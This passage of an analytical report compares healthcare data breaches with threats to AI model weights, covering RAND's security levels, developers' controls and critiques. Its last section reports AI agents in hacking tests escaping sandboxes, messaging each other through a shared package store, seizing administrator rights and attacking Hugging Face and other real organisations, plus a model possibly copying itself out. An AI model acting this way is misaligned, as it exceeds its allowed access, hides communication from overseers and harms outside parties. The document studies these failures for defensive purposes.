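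The four members of Singapore's Committee of Inquiry were a retired senior judge, the chairman of a security company, a healthcare executive and a trade union leader, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Public Report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019). The committee's report is 454 pages long, and barnoldlaw's *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019), a law blog post, reprints its executive summary.

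The attacker got in around 23 August 2017, probably through phishing, then lay dormant for several months. From December it moved through the network and took over many user and administrator accounts. Its target was the database of electronic patient records, which staff used through Citrix servers. These servers run a program centrally and display it on the user's screen. The attacker reached Citrix servers at Singapore General Hospital and from May 2018 tried unsuccessfully to log in to the database from there.

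On 11 June, IT administrators noticed unauthorised logins to the Citrix servers and failed attempts to open the database. They saw more on 12, 13 and 26 June. On 26 June, the attacker obtained working database credentials without the administrators' knowledge, and began copying data the next day. The copying continued until 4 July, when an administrator spotted suspicious queries and worked with colleagues to stop them and block any more. The attacker made no successful queries after that.

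The staff who saw these signs therefore had 16 days to prevent the theft. But for four weeks, only IT staff, the security team and middle managers knew about the matter. Senior managers heard about it on 9 July, and the national Cyber Security Agency heard a day later.

#### Why staff kept quiet

SingHealth owned the systems, but a separate company, Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), ran them and was responsible for security and incident reporting. The committee praised several IHiS administrators for their vigilance. They had noticed signs of an attack but did not realise the signs were connected, and they had no procedure for how or when to report them.

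Two people did have the job of deciding, the manager responsible for responding to security incidents and the information security officer for the SingHealth group. Both misunderstood what counted as a security incident and when to report one. The incident manager also held back because he expected more pressure on himself and his team once management knew. The committee also saw signs of worry that a false alarm would look bad. The security officer did not understand what colleagues had told him, did not try to find out more, and left the decision to the incident manager.

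Unlike the HSE, IHiS had filled the relevant posts, but the people in them had reasons to delay reporting. The committee recommended rules that leave less to personal judgement, such as a response plan stating that even a failed attempt to break into a system is a reportable incident.

SingHealth was responsible for the system, but its managers had little insight into the cyber risks and depended entirely on IHiS, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Government's response to the report of the COI into the cyber attack* (2019).

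The first official account, the Ministry of Health's breach announcement *SingHealth's IT System Target of Cyberattack*, put the authorities in a better light than the inquiry did. It began on 4 July, when administrators detected unusual activity and "acted immediately to halt" it. This was accurate but incomplete, because the inquiry traced the first signs to 11 June, before any data had left, which meant that a chance to prevent the theft had been missed. Without the inquiry, the public might never have learned about the weeks before 4 July.

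#### How the attacker reached the data

The committee considered the attacker skilled. The attacker used customised malware, kept several backdoors and tried various ways into the database, but also relied on weaknesses that IHiS could have removed. IHiS had kept a network connection open between the Citrix servers and the database for administrative tools, although it didn't need to. Administrators were supposed to log in to the Citrix servers with two-factor authentication, but the attacker used other ways of logging in that didn't require it. A programming flaw in the records software probably exposed the database credentials.

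In early 2017, testers whom IHiS allowed to attack the network had already found weak administrator passwords and poor separation around important servers. The committee called the effort to fix these problems mismanaged and inadequate, and several remained open when the attacker arrived. It concluded that a determined group might well have got into the network anyway, but that the group's success in taking the data "was not inevitable".

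The events of 4 July support this, because a few administrators stopped the copying with measures they could have taken three weeks earlier. Blocking the attacker in June might not have ended the attack, though. The attacker had several footholds, and investigators saw more malicious activity on 19 July, after more than a week of work to remove the attacker. SingHealth then disconnected its staff's computers from the open internet.

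#### Why this case is closest to a theft of weights

Of the health cases, this one looks most like an attempt to steal a model. The attacker wanted a particular set of data, made no demand and was willing to wait. The Ministry of Health said the attacker was neither a casual hacker nor a criminal gang, and the committee compared the attacker to an advanced persistent threat, a term for a well-resourced group, often working for a state, that stays in a network for a long time. The data was also in a known place that many legitimate users had to reach. Model weights are similar, because the servers that run a model have to read them.

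The attacker had access for about ten months before copying began, compared with eight weeks between entry and encryption at the HSE. Unusual database queries, rather than an antivirus alert, revealed the theft, which suggests that monitoring the valuable data itself can work when the defences around it have failed. The committee recommended monitoring patient databases in real time.

The main difference from weight theft is the amount of data. The personal details of 1.5 million SingHealth patients would probably fit into less than a gigabyte, so a cap on outgoing traffic would hardly have slowed the attacker. The compressed weights of a large model take up more than a thousand times as much space, so the same kind of cap is far more useful to a developer.

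### Change Healthcare, United States, 2024

Change Healthcare passes claims and payments between American doctors, pharmacies and insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns one of the country's largest health insurers, completed its purchase of the company in October 2022, about 16 months before the attack.

UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate Finance Committee that on 12 February 2024 criminals used compromised credentials to log in to a Citrix portal, which gave remote access to desktops (Witty, 2024, *Testimony of Andrew Witty*). The portal did not have MFA. The intruders moved to other systems, copied data and, nine days after entering, encrypted Change's systems with ransomware. The group called itself ALPHV or BlackCat.

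Witty told the senators that MFA was already compulsory throughout UnitedHealth, according to Roll Call's *Change Healthcare lacked safeguards even as it gave security advice* (2024). As the headline suggests, Change had also been recommending MFA to others. When Witty testified, ten weeks after the ransomware struck, the company was still trying to work out why this server lacked it, Murphy reported for the Associated Press in *Change Healthcare cyberattack was due to a lack of multifactor authentication*.

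The purchase may be part of the explanation. A company that buys another takes on its old servers and accounts, and can't be sure they follow its own security rules until someone checks. Witty told the senators that UnitedHealth had been upgrading Change's older technology. But 16 months is a long time to leave a remote-access portal unprotected, since finding every internet-facing login page is one of the easier checks a new owner can make.

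UnitedHealth had plenty of money for security, with 2023 revenue of more than $370 billion, many times the HSE's entire budget. Witty also told the committee that the company repelled more than 450,000 attempted intrusions a year. Bloomberg Government's *UnitedHealth Hack Put Data of One in Three Americans at Risk* noted that the nature of those attempts was unclear. Even if all of them were serious, the figure would be weak evidence of good security, because the criminals needed only one login that worked.

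#### Containment, ransom and data

UnitedHealth cut its connections to Change's data centres as soon as it discovered the ransomware. According to Witty, there has never been any evidence that the attack spread to the rest of the group or to customers. This is the best result for separation in any of the cases. The two companies' incomplete integration may have helped keep the intruders out of the group's other systems, although Witty did not discuss that. It could also have left the portal outside the group's rules.

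Containing the attack did not help those who relied on Change. Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and some medical practices struggled to pay their staff. By 26 April, UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion in early payments and interest-free loans to health providers. Change's payment processing was back to about 86 percent of its former level by the time of the hearing. The company had replaced thousands of laptops and rebuilt its data centre network instead of trying to clean it.

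Witty said that the decision to pay the ransom was his and one of the hardest he had ever made. At the hearing he confirmed that the payment was $22 million in Bitcoin. It did not secure the data, since it could at best buy a promise to delete a copy, and nobody could check that the promise was kept. In April a second group, RansomHub, claimed to hold the files and demanded money for them.

The company took more than a year to establish how many people the breach had affected. In his written testimony, Witty gave no number and said only that the files could cover "a substantial proportion of people in America". At the hearings that week, the estimate was one in three. In 2025 UnitedHealth put the total at about 190 million, more than half the population, making this the largest breach of health data ever reported in the United States.

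Witty's account is the weakest of the main sources here on what went wrong inside the company. He was apologising to Congress and defending his response at the same time. He did not explain how the criminals got the password, described their movements in one sentence, and did not say whether any security software raised an alarm during the nine days. Bloomberg Government reported that the criminals took data undetected for more than a week, but that could also be true if there was an alert and nobody read it. A review like PwC's might have settled this, but UnitedHealth has not published one.

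### Advanced, a supplier to the NHS, 2022

In August 2022 ransomware struck the health and care business of Advanced, a British software company that supplied systems to the NHS and to care homes. The attack disrupted NHS 111, the telephone line for urgent medical advice, and some health workers could not open patient records. The NHS's own networks had not failed, and no trust could have prevented the attack by patching its own computers.

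The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined Advanced £3.07 million in March 2025. It found that the attackers had entered through a customer's account that had no MFA, which Advanced had installed on many but not all of its systems. The regulator also criticised Advanced's patching and found that it had not searched its systems thoroughly for known weaknesses.

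The attackers took personal information about 79,404 people. For 890 people who received care at home, it included instructions for getting into their houses. The breach was much smaller than Change Healthcare's, but those instructions could have put people in physical danger, so the number of records stolen is a poor guide to the harm a theft can do.

As with Change Healthcare, much of the harm fell on customers, who had no control over the supplier's login rules and probably couldn't see them. In this case, however, the weak account belonged to a customer. A supplier that lets outsiders into its systems has to protect their logins as carefully as those of its own staff, even though it cannot train the outsiders or watch what they do with their passwords.

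### Where the cases agree and differ

The clearest pattern is incomplete MFA coverage. SingHealth, Change Healthcare and Advanced all had MFA, but each attacker used a login that it did not cover. This was a second route to the same servers at SingHealth, a single portal at Change Healthcare and a customer's account at Advanced. An organisation can therefore truthfully say that it requires MFA and still be open to anyone with a stolen password. A more useful measure is the number of ways to log in without MFA, which an organisation can count only if it has a complete list of ways to log in.

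MFA would not have stopped WannaCry, which did not need a login. It would probably not have stopped the first infection at the HSE either, because that came from an email attachment. Patching would have protected the English trusts, but nothing in Witty's testimony suggests that it would have kept the intruders out of Change Healthcare. No single control would have stopped all five attacks, but in each case at least one cheap, familiar measure would have made the attack much harder.

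The cases also give mixed evidence on how much it matters to put someone in charge. PwC treated the absence of a security chief as a serious gap at the HSE. But SingHealth had people with formal responsibility who did nothing useful with it, and UnitedHealth had a clear rule but did not apply it to one of its servers. The English auditors found no clear relationship between infections and leadership ratings. The evidence favours a narrower version of PwC's point, that somebody has to be able to check whether a rule is being followed and make people act when it isn't.

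A shortage of money is a plausible cause of the failures at the HSE and in parts of the NHS, but it doesn't explain those at UnitedHealth, which could have afforded any control on the list. Legacy systems explain even less, because they played only a small part in WannaCry and their role at the HSE is unclear.

These cases are a biased sample, because organisations that stop an attack early seldom publish a review. The five cases show that victims had these failures, but not that they had them more often than other organisations. The NHS inspections suggest that the failures were widespread, since none of the 88 trusts passed and most of them escaped the worm. The strongest evidence that a failure mattered is the sequence of events in each case, such as the entry through a portal without MFA or the 16 days between the first warning and the theft in Singapore.

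The table sets out the five cases. "Not established" means the public evidence described here is not enough to tell whether the failure played a part.

| Failure | HSE, 2021 | WannaCry, 2017 | SingHealth, 2018 | Change Healthcare, 2024 | Advanced, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old or unpatched systems | Yes, but role unclear | Yes, the main cause | Yes, known weaknesses left open | Not established | Yes, poor patching |
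| Missing MFA | Yes, but role unclear | Irrelevant to the worm | Yes, logins that bypassed it | Yes, on the entry portal | Yes, on a customer's account |
| Missed alerts | Yes, for six weeks | Yes, patch warnings | Yes, seen but reported late | Not established | Not established |
| Unclear responsibility | Yes, no security chief | Yes, nobody checked or enforced patching | Partly, named staff misunderstood their duties | Not established | Not established |
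| Suppliers | Partly, a contractor misjudged an alert | Partly, poor support for scanners | Yes, a separate company ran the IT | Yes, Change was the supplier | Yes, Advanced was the supplier |
| Flat network | Yes | Partly, a shared national network | Partly, a needless link to the database | Partly, spread within Change only | Not established |

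## How could model weights be stolen, and how well are they guarded now?

Nobody has publicly confirmed that intruders have stolen a frontier model's weights, so nobody has published a review of such a theft. People who work on the problem study possible attacks instead, and most use terms from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report that describes 38 ways to get at a model's weights, five grades of attacker and five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

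RAND's researchers wanted to give security teams and policymakers a common way to describe how well a developer is protected. Until then, each company had its own view of who might attack it and how, and kept much of it confidential. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists who worked on national security. The others came from the security industry, had worked at frontier developers or specialised in insider threats.

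The researchers looked for evidence that each suggested attack had succeeded against a real computer system. They kept an attack without such evidence only if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said it had already happened in secret.

### The routes to the weights

RAND's researchers sorted the 38 ways an attacker could get in, which they call attack vectors, into nine categories. The table compares these categories with the five health cases.

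| Category | Examples | Match in the health cases |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting a known flaw or a zero-day | WannaCry; Hospitals A and B in Ireland |
| Compromising existing credentials | Phishing, cracking passwords, turning an ordinary account into a privileged one | HSE, SingHealth, Change Healthcare |
| Undermining the access control system | Breaking the encryption or the login software itself | None established |
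| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong settings, less protected copies, a second and weaker way to log in | SingHealth, Change Healthcare, Advanced |
| AI-specific attacks | Flaws in machine-learning software, imitating a model by querying it | None |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Wiretaps, reading signals that equipment gives off | None |
| Physical access | Planted devices, armed break-ins | None |
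| Supply chain attacks | Breaking into a supplier that holds the data, or tampering with outside code | Advanced, Change Healthcare |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, blackmail, getting an agent hired | None |

A real attack usually combines several vectors, as the attacks on the HSE and SingHealth did. The health cases match only four of the nine categories, including most of the cheap methods. The other five aren't necessarily rare, because a ransom gang doesn't need a wiretap if a stolen password works, and the victim of a wiretap may never find out. The most important gap is probably human intelligence. None of the reviews traced an attack to a bribed or planted employee, but a frontier developer has to trust some of its staff with the systems that hold the weights. The health cases are therefore a good guide to what a criminal would try first, but a poor one to what an intelligence agency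 could add.

### Five grades of attacker and five levels of security

RAND's researchers graded attackers by the resources behind a particular operation. Each security level should stop operations up to the matching grade.

| Level | Operations it should stop | RAND's rough measure of the largest such operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
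| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies and similar institutions | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, with a state's resources behind them |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 leading specialists, several years, $1 billion |

The grades describe operations, so an attack by a government does not always get the top grade. The British and American governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, but a free patch was enough to stop it. Criminals attacked the HSE with well-known tools, which probably puts that attack in the second or third grade. The SingHealth attacker was more patient and used customised malware, which probably puts that attack in the third or fourth. A developer that had reached SL3 should therefore have withstood nearly all the recorded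 healthcare attacks, with SingHealth the most likely exception.

Reaching a security level takes more than one or two controls, because an attacker needs only one route that works. RAND's researchers therefore listed measures for each level, from passwords to personnel. Some of the SL3 measures limit how people use the weights. Most work with a model doesn't require anyone to read the whole file, so a developer can give staff an interface that runs the model without letting them copy the weights. Hospitals could do much less of this with patient records, because doctors and nurses have to read them.

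The top two levels are much harder to reach. Customers use the models over the internet at all hours, so a developer can't disconnect the servers that hold the weights. In 2024, RAND's researchers thought that no company could reach SL5 without help from national security agencies, and that some of the measures would take years to develop. They described even SL5 as a system that could plausibly, but not certainly, stop the strongest attackers.

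The scale rests on expert judgement, not on measured rates of successful break-ins. Experts estimated how feasible each vector would be for each grade of attacker, and RAND's researchers averaged and rounded the answers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The researchers asked them to focus on scores they thought were wrong, which was a sensible way to find mistakes but makes it hard to say how many experts supported any one score. The experts also disagreed strongly on some points. The researchers describe the grades as thresholds along a continuum, so the difference between "at SL3" and "just below SL3" should not be given much weight.

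The levels also cover only the theft, copying or imitation of a model. They don't measure how well a developer could stop an intruder from secretly altering the model's weights or shutting down its service, which was the main harm to hospitals.

### Stealing the method instead of the model

A thief who learns how a developer made its weights may not need to steal them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's approach from weights to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It identifies 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and proposes five insight security levels to match the five grades of attacker.

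Insights are in some ways harder to protect than weights. They are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. Limiting outgoing data does not prevent such leaks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, so that each employee knows only the part they need. At the third level, a developer would formally classify its secrets and add controls on insiders and suppliers. The two highest levels could involve isolated buildings, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

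Such rules would slow research, because researchers make progress partly by telling one another what they have found. Security measures similarly got in the way of clinical staff in Irish and English hospitals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave it to each organisation to decide which insights justify the rules.

A thief who stole the insights but not the weights would still have to gather data and pay for a training run, so the theft would save less money. The two thefts complement each other, because a thief with both could go on to build the next model.

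### What Anthropic says it does

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The company has revised it many times, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic applies stronger protections to models that could do more harm. These include AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic's own standard, which is different from RAND's SL3.

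According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model, had ASL-3 protections, which included controls against theft of the weights. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model with weaker knowledge of biology and chemistry, had the less extensive ASL-2 protections. It makes sense to spend the most on guarding the models whose theft would do the most damage, provided the developer has judged their abilities correctly.

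Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists weight security separately among the measures for blocking harmful actions by Anthropic's own AI models. The February report also covered the risk that a model might copy itself out of the company and operate independently. RAND's grades measure attackers by their people, money and time, so they don't fit this case well, because a model working inside the company may already have legitimate access to many systems, much like an employee.

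The August report also lists ten controls on weights, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is. Five of them govern who can do what:

- Staff log in with hardware security keys.
- Only authorised devices can connect.
- Accounts with special powers over the company's cloud systems must prove their identity again every hour.
- The systems reject privileged operations that come from unapproved network locations.
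- Access to weights needs two-party approval.

Three more restrict the environment around the weights. Only approved programs can run (binary allowlisting), the weights can be stored only in certain cloud locations, and the network is divided into segments. The last two are limits on outbound bandwidth and central monitoring for unusual activity.

This is a far stronger list than the HSE could have produced in 2021, but a list of controls doesn't show how completely a company applies them. Anthropic attached caveats to six of the ten controls, then removed the caveats from the public version without indicating which controls they covered. It has a good reason to withhold them, since a published gap would help an attacker. But gaps in MFA coverage helped the intruders in three of the five health cases, so outsiders would most like to read the missing caveats.

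Anthropic is more open about which attackers it does not expect to stop. According to the blogger at ai.rud.is, its ASL-3 protections are meant for criminal groups, hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) and corporate spies, but not for sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several new zero-days. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers.

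The company also expects protection to become harder. It is adding computing power from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to target. AI models are improving faster than defences, and attackers can use them too. The company has an interest in how people judge its efforts, but these forecasts could hurt its reputation as much as help it, since they imply that its controls will protect less each year if they stay the same.

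The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found some of the August disclosures alarming, but they moderately improved his view of the company because he had assumed that mistakes at least as bad existed and had not expected Anthropic to reveal them. The health reviews support reading disclosures this way. Ireland published PwC's findings and UnitedHealth published nothing comparable, but this does not show that UnitedHealth's security had fewer faults.

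### What other developers have published

OpenAI said in a June 2024 post that more than one person had to approve access to the storage holding its research models' weights, and that this storage was not directly exposed to the internet. It also said that computers in the research environment could send data only to approved destinations. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had since tightened its security, keeping some sensitive technology on computers without an internet connection and blocking outgoing connections unless staff had approved them.

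These measures overlap heavily with Anthropic's, especially two-party approval and control of outgoing traffic. The 2024 post did not place OpenAI on RAND's scale, though, and it describes systems from more than two years ago.

In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommended security roughly in line with RAND's SL2 for a model that could significantly help people seeking biological or chemical weapons, and roughly SL4 for one that could fully automate the work of the company's AI researchers. These recommendations are for models that reach certain abilities, so they don't show what level Google DeepMind has reached. For a broadly similar weapons risk, Anthropic chose protections aimed at organised criminals, which are closer to SL3.

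Google DeepMind has also argued that strong security at one developer is worth much less if others don't match it. That is true of dangerous abilities that several models share, because a thief can steal from whichever company is easiest to break into, but it is less true of a model that is well ahead of the rest.

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models. Anthropic described the same limit. Developers that publish their weights, such as Moonshot, have nothing left to protect after release, so RAND's researchers excluded published models from their study.

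The leading companies expect governments to target them. OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA, and the chief executive of the intelligence company Strider thinks large technology companies now face the same kind of targeting as countries (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Hiring people who know how spies work is a reasonable step, but SingHealth's contractor also had people in the right posts when SingHealth was attacked, so what the new hires can change inside the company matters more than where they worked before.

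### Does Anthropic meet its own standard?

Critics have questioned whether Anthropic keeps its security promises. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied ASL-3 protections, to Claude Opus 4, Anthropic changed its policy to narrow the range of insiders that the standard had to stop. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a company should not quietly lower a requirement just before it has to meet it. Anthropic could fairly reply that stopping every insider who already works with the weights was never realistic for a company like it. But outsiders can't rely much on a standard that the company can revise whenever it becomes inconvenient.

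Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic runs its models on computers that belong to large cloud companies, some of which compete with it, and their staff can physically reach the machines. Habryka argued that if a team at one of these companies set out to steal the weights, Anthropic probably couldn't stop it.

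Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told Habryka that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and has made no exceptions, but that he can't discuss particular partners. This leaves open the question Habryka's argument depends on, which is whether the promise covers theft by a cloud company's own employees. They could be seen either as corporate spies, who are in scope, or as sophisticated insiders, who are out of scope.

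A cloud company may be unlikely to steal a customer's weights, since it would lose many other customers if caught. But an outsider who broke into the company would have much the same access as its staff. Anthropic's weights can't be much safer than the data centres that hold them, just as SingHealth's data was only as safe as the contractor that ran its systems.

According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic's August 2026 report described its protection of Claude Opus 4 and stronger models as inadequate. Anthropic maintains that it meets a narrower standard, which leaves out the most capable attackers, but admits that it falls short of the one these models call for. Critics dispute only the claim that it meets the narrower standard.

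### How outsiders rate the companies

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal, who summarised the article the next day, attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the report. The Israeli news report *חשש בארה"ב* (ynet, 2026) gives the same rating and says the companies can cope with routine attacks but remain exposed to advanced espionage by states such as China.

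Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has examined how both companies protect themselves, told the newspaper on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what they would need against a country like China.

Anthropic disputed the article's description of the assessments because RAND had no access to the company's internal systems. This is a fair objection to any precise rating, since outside assessors can miss controls that a company keeps secret, and details they cannot see may determine whether it reaches SL3 or falls slightly short. But they can also miss faults, and in the health cases, including the inspections of English trusts and Singapore's public inquiry, a closer look usually revealed more of them. RAND's lack of access makes its rating less certain, but it gives no reason to think that the true level is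 higher.

The rating also fits Anthropic's account fairly well. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs, while ASL-3 does not cover sophisticated insiders. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall just short of SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, rates frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3. This judgement may draw on the same public documents and conversations, so it is only weak additional evidence.

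Whether the companies meet SL3 hardly matters for the most serious risk, because SL4 is the lowest level designed to stop ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies. Neither the companies nor their critics suggest that anyone has reached SL4.

Stronger security would cost money, and Rosen thinks it could also slow the development of new models, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. She thinks the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. She also wants the government to share classified threat assessments and specialist expertise, which no company can produce for itself. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "could do a lot more" and that governments should require it. She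 pointed to the gap between how the companies describe the dangers of AI and what they spend on security.

Frontier developers do face competitive pressure, which resembles the reason English trusts gave for putting off patches. But Neuberger has the stronger argument about money, because these developers don't have the HSE's history of low investment. If they stay near SL3, it is partly because they have chosen speed, and a company that says its product could be catastrophic in the wrong hands has less excuse for that choice than a hospital does.

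Meanwhile, the weights are becoming more valuable. The rating appeared two days after the US National Security Agency warned that AI companies had made discoveries that threaten some widely used encryption. According to ynet, American authorities said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread. Even so, a state that stole a model capable of such discoveries might be able to repeat them and use the results on encrypted messages it had already collected.

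### Copying a model without stealing it

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a very large number of queries and training another model on the answers. Securing the weights does not prevent this, because the rival uses the model as a customer would, without access to the weights.

Developers need separate defences against people training a copy on a model's outputs. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replaces some of the model's written reasoning with shorter paraphrases, which are less useful for training a copy. In Anthropic's tests, this clearly reduced what a copying model gained in coding and hacking, with mixed results in biology. However, the blogger at ai.rud.is quotes Anthropic's admission that the defences are "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them. Anthropic expects that blocking this kind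 of copying, together with stricter checks on customers, will make stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

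## Have AI developers shown the same failures?

AI developers have largely shown the same failures. OpenAI's staff set early warnings aside, and Anthropic left a safety control off for months without noticing. Contractors and outside researchers have got in through suppliers' systems, and old settings have let AI models do damage. No public incident is a confirmed theft of weights from a leading model whose developer keeps them private. In most cases the company lost control of something else, such as the use of a model, some business data or part of its research network. Some of the intruders were the developers' own AI models, and the healthcare reviews describe no similar case.

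### The alerts at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer by themselves. OpenAI was measuring their hacking skills with a test called ExploitGym and had turned off some safeguards to see the full extent of those skills. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

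The sandboxes shared an internal store of software packages so that agents could install tools without going online. Agents began misusing the store during training runs two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent left a message there for other agents on 12 May, and on 26 May agents used the store to reach the internet. Around that time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the store for messages and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. The team neither stopped the work nor told senior staff, according to *OpenAI offers straight-laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong.

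On 27 June a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff decided to let the run continue. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before.

The agents used the store so heavily that it crashed on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found accounts and software that the agents had planted there. OpenAI rebuilt the store, closed the flaw the agents had used and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. It concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling this incident did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although other staff had come across it in May and June.

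Early on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through the rebuilt store. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised a new alert because agents were now attacking OpenAI's own systems. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered the link between the two incidents when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials found in its investigation and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

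About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the shutdown, roughly as long as the HSE's intruders had. The HSE restarted servers and OpenAI rebuilt a service, but neither step removed the intruder. OpenAI, however, did have people who could interpret alerts. Its responders correctly identified the source in June, but that did not settle whether the activity was dangerous. Knowing the source may be why they let the run continue, since agents in a hacking test are expected to hack.

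OpenAI accepts that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response. It also says that monitoring the agents' written reasoning, as it now does, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach and had no effect.

### Controls that failed without anyone noticing

Anthropic runs filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which summarises the company's August 2026 risk report. About 50,000 people had unfiltered access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted these people, but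 Anthropic concedes that before April 2026 someone with dangerous intentions could probably have got a job at one of the firms.

A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking. It also stopped the system from recording which exchanges the filters would have caught, so nothing reached a reviewer for eleven months. The HSE's antivirus software, by comparison, recorded what it failed to block.

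Anthropic had kept the transcripts, and in 2026 it used another model to search all of them and mark those that were high risk. Of the 1,197 marked, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from exercises that deliberately tested the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly reassuring, provided the model missed little.

Anthropic has not made public how it discovered the gap. In February 2026, while the gap was still open, the company published a risk report that left out these platforms. It has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

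The gap affects how far outsiders can trust a list of controls, though it did not involve model weights. Anthropic could truthfully have said throughout those eleven months that it had filters for biological weapons. Outsiders have the same reason to doubt its ten published controls on weights.

#### Test runs with an open connection

The second unnoticed failure was in Anthropic's hacking tests. An outside partner built the test environments, and the models were told they had no internet access. In some runs an internet connection was open by mistake, and models attacked real organisations while trying to complete their exercises. Anthropic counts four such incidents across seven runs. In one, a model mistook a real company for the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

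Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months, according to Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress who wrote to the company's chief executive (Casar, 2026). Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Casar saw nothing to suggest that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

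The three-month figure was an underestimate. The first review covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set of others. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. It then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The blogger thezvi writes that the model had open internet access in all 141,006 runs of the first review. Anthropic says only that it believed the model could have had access in those runs. Thezvi's main objection holds under either description. Anthropic had argued that its monitoring would reveal seriously misbehaving models, but the monitoring had not revealed these.

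Two decisions explain most of the delay. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It also reviewed most test runs only by sampling them afterwards. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitor read 0.2 percent of the category of traffic in which the incidents occurred. The incidents involved neither a break-in at Anthropic nor its own networks.

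### Suppliers

A few contractors exploited another flaw in the platforms with the missing filters to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a company's models. They worked for data-labelling firms, which supply people to rate models' answers and write training examples. The contractors used the key for models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

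Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026. The route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two of them. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip. Nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks, according to The Next Web.

Anthropic deserves credit for responding quickly, but the case is a poor guide to a theft of weights. The contractors had nothing left to use once Anthropic closed the route, whereas a stolen copy of the weights would have kept working.

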